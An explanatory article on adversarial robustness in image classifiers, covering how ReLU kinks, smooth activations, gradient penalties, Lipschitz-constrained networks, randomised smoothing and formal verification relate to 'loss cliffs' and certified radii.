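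This can disrupt training. For a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, test accuracy fell when the chosen derivative was more than about 0.1 from zero. With batch normalisation, the choice no longer affected accuracy. The result was similar for a fully connected network on MNIST. A ResNet-18 was more sensitive. Without normalisation, Bertoin and colleagues couldn't train it with values beyond 0.2, and even with normalisation the choice affected its test accuracy.

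In 32-bit arithmetic, batch normalisation made affected weight settings more common, so its benefit didn't come from avoiding exact zeros. Bertoin and colleagues call this counterintuitive and leave the explanation to future work.

This has little bearing on loss cliffs. The derivative chosen for ReLU at zero affects the gradients that the software computes, but a network with fixed weights has the same logits and loss surface whichever value is chosen. In the one-unit example, z is −0.01 at x = 0, which is much too far from zero to be a rounding error, so the gradient there is 0 under every convention.

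The two problems overlap only when an image is exactly on an edge, as in the earlier example m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x). Setting ReLU's derivative at zero to 1 would then point PGD towards the cliff. If the edge is even slightly to the right of the image, by more than rounding error, this choice no longer helps.

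## Do smooth activation functions prevent them?

Smooth activation functions remove the ReLU's sudden change of slope, but a smooth network with large enough weights can still bend almost as sharply. Smooth activations help most clearly in training, where gradient penalties work much better and adversarial training often works somewhat better.

### What smoothness changes

Suppose the gradient of a two-class margin is zero at an image and changes by at most β per unit of distance. At a distance s from the image, the slope is then at most βs. Integrating this slope over a distance t shows that the margin falls by at most ½βt². The loss can't rise by more than the margin falls, so it rises by at most ½βt².

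A ReLU network with a kink in its margin has no finite β, because the gradient jumps there. Its Lipschitz constant K guarantees only that the margin falls by at most Kt over a distance t, even if the gradient at the image is zero. In a smooth network with a known β, a zero gradient limits the fall to βt²/2. With K = 1,000 and β = 2,000, the limits at a distance of 0.02 are 20 for the ReLU network and 0.4 for the smooth one.

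### Rounding the kink

Woods and colleagues used a smooth activation that they call the Half-Huber ReLU:

- f(z) = 0 for z below 0
- f(z) = d·z² for z from 0 to 1/(2d)
- f(z) = z − 1/(4d) for larger z

The parameter d (not the distance d from earlier sections) controls how sharp the bend is. The slope rises from 0 to 1 across the bend, with a constant second derivative of 2d. Woods and colleagues tried only d = 1, which gives a bend 0.5 wide.

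The table shows what happens when f replaces the ReLU in the one-unit example, with d = 1.

| Margin | Class changes at | Margin reaches −5 at | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01) | 0.015 | 0.02 | None |
| 5 − 1000·f(x − 0.01) | 0.081 | 0.11 | 2,000 |
| 5 − 31.6·f(31.6(x − 0.01)) | 0.023 | 0.028 | 63,000 |
| 5 − 10·f(100(x − 0.01)) | 0.0175 | 0.0225 | 200,000 |

Changing only the activation moves the confident mistake from 0.02 to 0.11, more than five times as far away. But in the last row, which has the same activation and the same maximum slope of 1,000, the mistake is back at 0.0225. A unit with output weight a and input weights w adds up to |a|‖w‖ to the slope, but up to 2d|a|‖w‖² to β. Scaling w up and a down by the same factor therefore sharpens the bend without increasing the maximum slope. This rescaling has no effect on a ReLU network. As the input weights grow in this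 way, the Half-Huber network gets arbitrarily close to the ReLU network, including its cliff.

Smoothness therefore guarantees a safe distance only if something limits the weights. Weight decay helps, but it doesn't penalise the gentlest row least. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1,000,000 for the version with weights of 1,000 and 1, but only about 2,000 for the version with two weights of 31.6. Among networks with the same maximum slope, it gives a smaller penalty to one whose mistake is at 0.028 than to one whose mistake is at 0.11.

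### Does the flat part disappear?

The Half-Huber ReLU is flat below zero, like ReLU. In every row of the table, the gradient at x = 0 is exactly zero, so PGD starting there never moves.

Other smooth activations have some slope below zero. Softplus is ln(1 + e^z). SiLU, also called Swish, is z/(1 + e^(−z)). GELU is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. These functions are analytic, meaning that near any point they equal their Taylor series. A network built only from analytic operations is analytic too, so its logits can't be constant throughout a small region unless they are constant everywhere. Rounding can still produce exactly flat stretches.

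The slope can still be tiny, and it can even point the wrong way. For example, the margin 5 − SiLU(1000(x − 0.01)) also reaches −5 at about x = 0.02. At x = 0, the unit's z is −10. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative z, then returns towards zero as z becomes more negative, and its slope at −10 is about −0.0004. The margin therefore rises to the right at x = 0, with a slope of about 0.4, so PGD moves left, away from the cliff. Softplus has no dip, so its slope would point the right way here.

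### Which units can a gradient penalty now reach?

With ReLU, a penalty on the logits' gradient has no effect on the biases, which determine where the edges are. A smooth activation partly fixes this. For a network with one hidden layer and activation σ, the input gradient G is the sum of aⱼσ′(zⱼ)wⱼ over the units, and the derivative of ‖G‖² with respect to a bias is

2aⱼ·σ″(zⱼ)·(G·wⱼ)

For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. For the Half-Huber ReLU, it is 2d inside the bend and zero outside it, so the penalty affects a unit's bias only when the unit is in its bend. If z has a standard normal distribution, which is roughly what batch normalisation produces with γ = 1 and β = 0, then for any one image about 19% of units are in the bend when d = 1. Another 31% are past the bend, where the penalty affects their weights but not their biases. The penalty has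 no effect on the remaining 50%, which are off.

For an image at x = 0.06 in the second row of the table, the unit's z is 0.05 and the margin's slope is −100. If only the bias can change, the penalty lowers it, which moves the foot of the slope from 0.01 towards the image. This effect fades as the foot gets closer, because G shrinks, so the margin ends up flat at the image with a slope starting right beside it. This is much safer than the equivalent position in a ReLU network. With β = 2,000, the margin can fall by 10 only over a further distance of at least 0.1, though with β = 200,000 that minimum drops to 0.01.

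With softplus, σ″ is never zero, so the penalty can affect every unit. But σ″ falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.000045 at z = −10, so it barely affects a unit that is far from switching on. Smoothness also doesn't help when active units cancel exactly, because G is then zero and so is the penalty's derivative with respect to every bias, whatever the activation.

### Half-Huber on CIFAR-10

The Half-Huber ReLU is the rounded ReLU in the earlier results for ψ = 12,000, where it raised clean accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0%. It also had better attack ARA and BTR ARA than a ReLU network with similar accuracy and a weaker penalty.

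The activation also changed how larger networks performed under the penalty. Making the network four times as deep had lowered accuracy with ReLU, but with Half-Huber and ψ = 14,000 it raised accuracy from 77.8% to 79.9%. Doubling the width instead raised it to 81.9%. The attack ARA stayed between 0.0129 and 0.0132. Woods and colleagues suggest that the smoother activation provided better gradients for training. If so, much of the accuracy that the ReLU network lost under the penalty was due to a training problem, and its low accuracy of 56.5% is weak evidence of what a network of that size can achieve while staying flat at its training images.

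Without the penalty, the choice of activation function made almost no difference. Under half-half L2,min adversarial training, the Half-Huber network reached 84.4% accuracy and an attack ARA of 0.0126, compared with 84.3% and 0.0122 for ReLU. Woods and colleagues had expected this, because the two functions are nearly the same and ordinary adversarial training doesn't penalise derivatives.

### Smooth adversarial training

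The activation can matter in larger experiments with adversarial training too. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images perturbed by one gradient step from a random start, with no pixel changing by more than 4/255. Under 200 steps of PGD, accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with SiLU, at 69.7% compared with 68.8%.

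One of their tests separates a smooth activation's effect on training from its effect on the finished network. They kept ReLU to compute the network's outputs, but in some of the gradient calculations during training they replaced its derivative with that of a sharpened softplus, ln(1 + e^(10z))/10.

| Where they replaced ReLU's derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
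| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Every network in the table is a ReLU network, kinks included, yet the last is nearly 4 points more robust than the first. Using the softplus for the outputs as well raised robustness to 38.7%. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from better gradients during training, not from removing the kinks in the finished network.

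Most of the smooth functions also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which could have caused the improvement. To check this, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and curves smoothly upward for positive ones. It reached 40.3%, so a smooth bend helps even when the activation has a flat part.

They also made a smooth activation, ELU, less smooth. ELU equals z for positive z and α(e^z − 1) for negative z, so it has a kink at zero unless α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a variant that stays smooth as α changes, lost only 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the kink itself harms this kind of training.

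The activation's effect on a single attack was smaller. When Xie and colleagues used the softplus derivative in place of ReLU's in a one-step attack, accuracy fell from 16.9% to 12.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one. ReLU's kinks made the gradient somewhat less useful to the attack, but it still found most of the adversarial examples.

### Smoother isn't always better

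On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU improved a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 2.3 points, but that SiLU and ELU lowered it. The networks using SiLU and ELU also had higher training error, so poor generalisation wasn't the only problem.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same two exceptions with a different adversarial training method. They propose that robustness depends on the activation's largest second derivative, and is best when that derivative is between 4 and 10. The last row of the table is a function they tuned to fall in that range.

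| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Sharpened SiLU | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The tuned function is SiLU(14z)/14. An ordinary SiLU network can compute exactly the same outputs if its weights absorb the factors of 14, so the 6.7-point gap between the two networks in the table must come from the weights that training tends to find, given the usual starting weights and weight decay. This is further evidence that the choice of activation matters mainly because it affects training.

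Yu and colleagues attribute the best range to the curvature of the loss over the weights, which was lowest in that range for networks trained without attacks. Curvature over the weights is weak evidence about cliffs in input space. They trained each network only once, so the exact range is uncertain, although the pattern appeared with three training methods, two network designs and two datasets. *Smooth Adversarial Training* recommends starting SmoothReLU with a largest second derivative of about 400, far above this range, though training can change that value.

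*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks smooth activations by the same measure and finds that lower curvature reduces the gap between training and test performance. This is compatible with the 2026 results, since an activation with lower curvature can reduce that gap while making the network worse on both training and test data.

### Gradient penalties with smooth activations

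Smoothness makes the largest difference when training penalises the input gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet classifiers on unaltered images with this loss:

0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/s)·‖∇L‖₁

L is the cross-entropy loss, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the input. Here ε is 4/255, and s is 0.225 to account for the scaling of the pixel values. The gradient predicts that the worst change of up to 4/255 per pixel would raise the loss by (ε/s)‖∇L‖₁.

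They applied this to a Swin transformer, an image classifier that uses attention and smooth activations. The table shows its accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation limits.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

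The penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training in 63% of the time per batch, without training on perturbed images. The gap between the two methods grew from 0.4 points at a perturbation size of 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. The quadratic bound predicts a similar pattern, because the penalty controls the slope at the image, while the possible error from curvature grows with the square of the distance from it. But adversarial training used perturbations of up to 4/255, which could also explain why its advantage was largest at that size.

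Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the role of the activation by replacing the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU and briefly retraining it. They then trained each version with both methods.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
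| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points and clean accuracy by 43 points when training with the penalty, but raised robust accuracy by 1 point with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that gradient descent on the penalty isn't guaranteed to work for a ReLU network because the network's gradient isn't differentiable everywhere.

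The experiment may exaggerate ReLU's weakness. To isolate the activation, the researchers kept batch normalisation in evaluation mode, which fixes its means and standard deviations. This removes batch-to-batch noise, which moves the edges of linear regions and can let the penalty act on units that are usually off. The penalty was also strong, and Woods and colleagues had trained ReLU networks successfully with weaker ones. Smooth activations alone didn't prevent training from collapsing if the learning rate was too high at the start or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

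The two ImageNet studies found different gains from changing the activation function in adversarial training. Switching a ResNet-50 from ReLU to SiLU gained 9.3 points in the 2020 study but only 1.8 in the 2024 one. The later study started from a trained network, used three attack steps instead of one, and followed a more modern training recipe. Any of these differences could have reduced the gain, so the 9.3-point figure may not apply to current training methods.

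### What this means for current classifiers

Modern vision transformers generally use smooth activations, most often GELU, so the 2019 paper's warning about ReLU doesn't apply directly to many current image classifiers. Their logits are unlikely to be exactly flat around an image, and a gradient penalty is more likely to train well. However, many robustness experiments still use the standard ResNets, which have ReLU activations.

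A smooth activation doesn't make a classifier robust by itself. The Swin transformer uses one, but with ordinary training its accuracy fell to zero under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255. Smooth activations also don't prevent softmax saturation, which can flatten the loss of any confident classifier.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report gradient norms that show how misleading this flatness can be. They attacked an ordinary ReLU ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Ten steps of PGD left 25 of them correctly classified, and AutoAttack left none. The average of ‖∇L‖₁ was 0.030 on those 25 images and 3,021 on the rest. Linear extrapolation from the 0.030 average gives a rise in the loss of only about 0.002 within the attack's limit, but a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. Judging by g, d and h, most of these 25 images are probably beside loss cliffs.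 Softmax saturation is the most likely cause, since AutoAttack includes a loss that avoids it, but confirming this would require the gradients of the logits.

An ordinary Swin transformer also had 277 images out of 10,000 that PGD failed to break, and AutoAttack broke all 277. The average ‖∇L‖₁ on these images was 546, so the loss was steep at some of them, but the gradient could still have been tiny at many others. AutoAttack also takes more steps than PGD, which used ten, and this could explain some of its success.

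## What can guarantee a neighbourhood without a cliff?

A guarantee has to show that no point within a given radius of a particular input gets a different predicted class. Measurements at the input can't show this without a limit on how much the classifier varies from point to point. Researchers get such a limit by constraining the network's Lipschitz constant, by averaging its predictions over random noise, or by working out which ReLU units can switch on or off nearby.

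### What a certificate means

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a radius with this property a certificate. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but even a confidently wrong prediction can have one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius.

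A certificate also limits the height of any cliff inside the radius. As long as the true class has the highest score, the loss can't exceed ln(k) for k classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. The loss just outside the radius can still be very high.

Measurements at the image alone can't guarantee that there is no cliff nearby. In the one-unit example, m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01), the edge could be much closer to x = 0 without changing the margin or any of its derivatives there. Testing more points can't guarantee it either, because the margin could still dip between them.

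### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

Suppose the logits together have a Lipschitz constant L in L2, and the network classifies an image correctly with margin M. A step of length t changes the list of logits by at most Lt. The most damaging change lowers the top logit by Lt/√2 and raises one rival by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2·Lt. The prediction therefore can't change within a distance of

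R = M/(√2·L)

A large margin guarantees little if L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certificate of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 by the formula.

The formula can underestimate how far the input can move before the class changes. In the one-unit example, the margin's Lipschitz constant of 1,000 guarantees a radius of only 5/1000 = 0.005, but the class changes at 0.015.

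For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a value of L too large to be useful. Designers of certified networks keep each layer's constant at 1 or below, so the product is at most 1. ReLU already meets this limit, and a weight matrix W meets it if multiplying by W never makes a vector longer.

One way to encourage this is to add a training penalty for each weight matrix W, equal to β/2 times the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W preserves the length of every vector. It acts on the weights directly, so it can shrink the weights of a unit that is off at every training image, which a penalty on the input gradient can't do. But training rarely brings the penalty to zero, so the limit holds only approximately. Stricter methods compute W with a formula that always produces an allowed matrix, or restrict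 each training step to such matrices.

### Kinks without cliffs

ReLU networks with constrained layers tend to be less steep than the limit allows. For example, |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, so the layer has a norm of √2. The output layer has the same norm. Dividing the weights of both layers by √2 reduces each norm to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

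Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers networks with constrained weights and an activation that, like ReLU, acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. Such a network must be linear if its output's gradient has a norm of 1 almost everywhere. ReLU loses part of the gradient at every unit that is off. When they limited networks to a Lipschitz constant of 10 on MNIST, the ReLU network reached only about 8. In the worst case, about 10% of its units were always on and so added no nonlinearity.

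GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value followed by the smaller, so both (3, −1) and (−1, 3) become (3, −1). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the signal going forward and of the gradient going back. A network can compute |x| using two layers that each have a norm of 1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give |x|.

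Kinks alone don't produce cliffs. GroupSort is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever two values in a group tie. If every hidden layer has a square, length-preserving weight matrix and the single output has weights of norm 1, the output's gradient has a norm of exactly 1 inside every linear region. Crossing a kink can therefore change the gradient's direction but not its length. The cliff that Woods and colleagues feared requires flat logits beside steep ones, which can't occur in this network.

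ReLU can do the same if the layer also passes its input straight through, since x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU residual networks, which are built from such layers, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed, bounded set of inputs.

Softmax can still flatten the loss of a constrained network, as in Walter and colleagues' take-off experiment. But multiplying all the logits by 50 doesn't change the certificate, because it multiplies both M and L by 50.

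### How accurate are Lipschitz networks?

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best recent results for this approach. Its network uses length-preserving matrices, takes the absolute value of some internal features, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the feature maps. The table gives the certified L2 accuracy of the largest LipNeXt network on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 (0.14) | Radius 72/255 (0.28) | Radius 108/255 (0.42) |
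|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network is as accurate on clean images as the ordinary ResNet-44 of Woods and colleagues, whose accuracy falls to chance at an L2 distance of about 0.18. However, the CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, and its training set included extra images generated by a diffusion model. A version with 256 million parameters, trained without those images, had a clean accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an L2 distance of 0.14.

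On ImageNet, the drop in accuracy is much larger. Hu and colleagues trained two networks with 2 billion parameters each. One has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. The other, trained for a radius of 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. An epoch of training takes about 18 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, but once the network is trained, each certificate takes only one forward pass.

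This approach doesn't yet suit the transformers that many current classifiers use. Standard attention multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope has no upper limit. Some researchers have designed replacements with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

Certificates can also be wrong because of programming or rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating a matrix's norm also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the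 certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), builds an averaged classifier g from any classifier f without constraining the network. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every input value, and returns the class that f chooses most often.

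Suppose f chooses the top class for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The answer of g can't change within an L2 distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noise. Moving the image by δ moves its whole cloud by δ, so most of the earlier noisy copies remain about as likely. For a given p, the vote falls fastest if the decision boundary of f is a flat plane perpendicular to δ, where the share of votes drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With the same numbers, a step of 0.25 can lower the share from 99% to no less than 91%, and lowering it to 50% takes a step of at least 0.58. The proof holds however steep f is. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed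 if p is all you know about f.

The effect on a cliff depends on how much space lies behind it. Consider a trough beside a CIFAR-10 image, with margin

5 − 1000·ReLU(s − 0.01) + 2000·ReLU(s − 0.02) − 1000·ReLU(s − 0.03)

where s is the distance moved along a direction u. The base classifier f is wrong only when s is between 0.015 and 0.025. With σ = 0.25, just 1.6% of the noisy copies land there, so p is 98.4% and the guaranteed radius is 0.54. An attacker can fool f with a step of 0.015, but not g.

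In the image version of the one-unit example, f is wrong everywhere beyond 0.015, so p is only 52.4% and the guaranteed radius is 0.015. Averaging leaves the decision boundary in place but removes the false confidence. At the original image, f gives the true class a probability of 99.3%, while the true class wins g's vote by only 52 to 48.

Adding noise only during training gives no such guarantee. It encourages f to be right on most noisy copies, but f can still be wrong in a small pocket that an attacker can find. When g takes a vote, a small pocket contains too few of the noisy copies to change the result. Training with noise still helps because it raises p. With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 14, and a network trained only on clean images may do badly on images with that much noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f with the same noise that g uses.

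### What smoothing costs

The guarantee covers only g. Anyone who uses f by itself to save time loses the guarantee.

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. But with so few copies, the vote was too close to decide for 12% of the images, and g gave no answer for them. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

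The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, they show only that p is at least 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this cutoff in a comparison of several smoothing methods on MNIST. At σ = 0.25, the best method has a certified accuracy of 96.9% at an L2 radius of 0.75, but every method has 0% at a radius of 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

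On ImageNet, the 2019 version of smoothing had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1, with clean accuracies of 67% and 57%. LipNeXt, in 2026, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. The smoothing figures come from a sample of 500 images, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large. The main advantage of LipNeXt is that it needs one forward pass instead of 100,000.

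Newer smoothing systems don't have to train the classifier on noisy images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) removes the noise with a diffusion model, then passes the result to a ready-made classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The drawback is that the diffusion model also has to process every noisy copy.

Woods and colleagues point out that smoothing protects against attacks that exist but that PGD can't find, including steps over a cliff. They use the results of Cohen and colleagues to calculate an attack ARA of 0.0065 for smoothing on CIFAR-10, well below the 0.0197 of their own best network. The comparison isn't quite fair to smoothing, because the smoothing score is based on guaranteed radii, while the score for their network is based on the smallest perturbations an attack found. If the attack missed any cliffs, 0.0197 is too high.

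All these radii are in L2, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. If every input value changes at once, an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet guarantees protection only when each changes by at most about 0.0026, or two thirds of a brightness step.

### Training for larger linear regions

Another approach is to move the edges of linear regions away from the training images. To increase the radius that their region-based method guarantees, Croce and colleagues add this penalty for each training image:

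max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

Here d_B is the distance to the nearest edge of the region, and d_D is the distance at which the affine formula predicts a change of class, counted as negative if the image is already misclassified. The constants γ_B and γ_D are the target distances, beyond which the penalty is zero.

This penalty affects the biases of units that are off, which a penalty on the logits' gradient does not. In the one-unit example, d_B is 0.01 at x = 0. With γ_B = 0.1, the edge term is 0.9, and lowering the unit's bias reduces it. Training therefore pushes the edge out to 0.1. The second term is zero because the logits are flat and the formula never predicts a change of class. The slope beyond the edge is still 1,000, so the cliff remains, but the network now has a guaranteed radius of 0.1.

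A real network has many edges near each image. Croce and colleagues therefore penalise several of the nearest ones at once, and reduce the number as training goes on. They found that the regions in normally trained networks were too small to give useful guarantees. With the penalty, they could calculate the exact distance to the nearest change of class for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. Increasing only the distance to the decision boundary wasn't enough for good guarantees. Networks that used only adversarial training often had no useful guarantee, even if they resisted attacks.

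Lee and colleagues also enlarge the regions, but to make the gradient stable so that it can help explain a prediction. Within a large region, the logits' gradient at the image is correct over a known distance, so the logits have no hidden cliff within that distance. The prediction can still change inside the region, because the logits can slope.

### Verifying a finished network

A verifier takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove that the predicted class can't change within that radius. It first calculates the range of values each hidden unit can take there. A unit whose z is always positive or always negative is easy to handle because it behaves linearly. For each of the other units, the verifier uses simpler limits that include everything the unit could do, and perhaps more. If the lowest margin possible under these limits is positive, the prediction is safe within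 the radius.

These limits can be too loose. For example, the margin 5 + 1000·ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(x) is always 5. If x is within 0.01 of zero, the two ReLU terms calculated separately range from 0 to 10 and from −10 to 0, which gives a lower limit of −5 for the margin. A verifier can avoid this by splitting the range into x below zero, where both units are off, and x above zero, where both are on. The margin is affine in each part, and its minimum is 5 in both.

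This method, called branch and bound, can settle every case if it runs long enough, but each undecided unit can double the number of parts. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods hadn't scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that even those networks needed special training that made them less expressive.

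Training a network to be easy to verify is now common. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that such training usually relies on the loose limits because they are easier to optimise, and leaves the tighter ones for branch and bound afterwards. Verification still takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 processors in each machine. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) allows branch and bound up to 150 seconds per image. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took that long, one machine would need about 17 days. The paper's own method calculates tighter limits for L2 perturbations and, without any splitting, outperforms strong earlier verifiers that use splitting on the paper's benchmarks.

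When a prediction isn't safe, a complete verifier returns a misclassified point within the radius, and it doesn't need a useful gradient at the image to do so. Repeating the search with smaller and smaller radii gives the distance d to the nearest misclassified point as precisely as you like. For a network small enough to verify, you could use this to count the loss cliffs directly, including those that PGD can't find.
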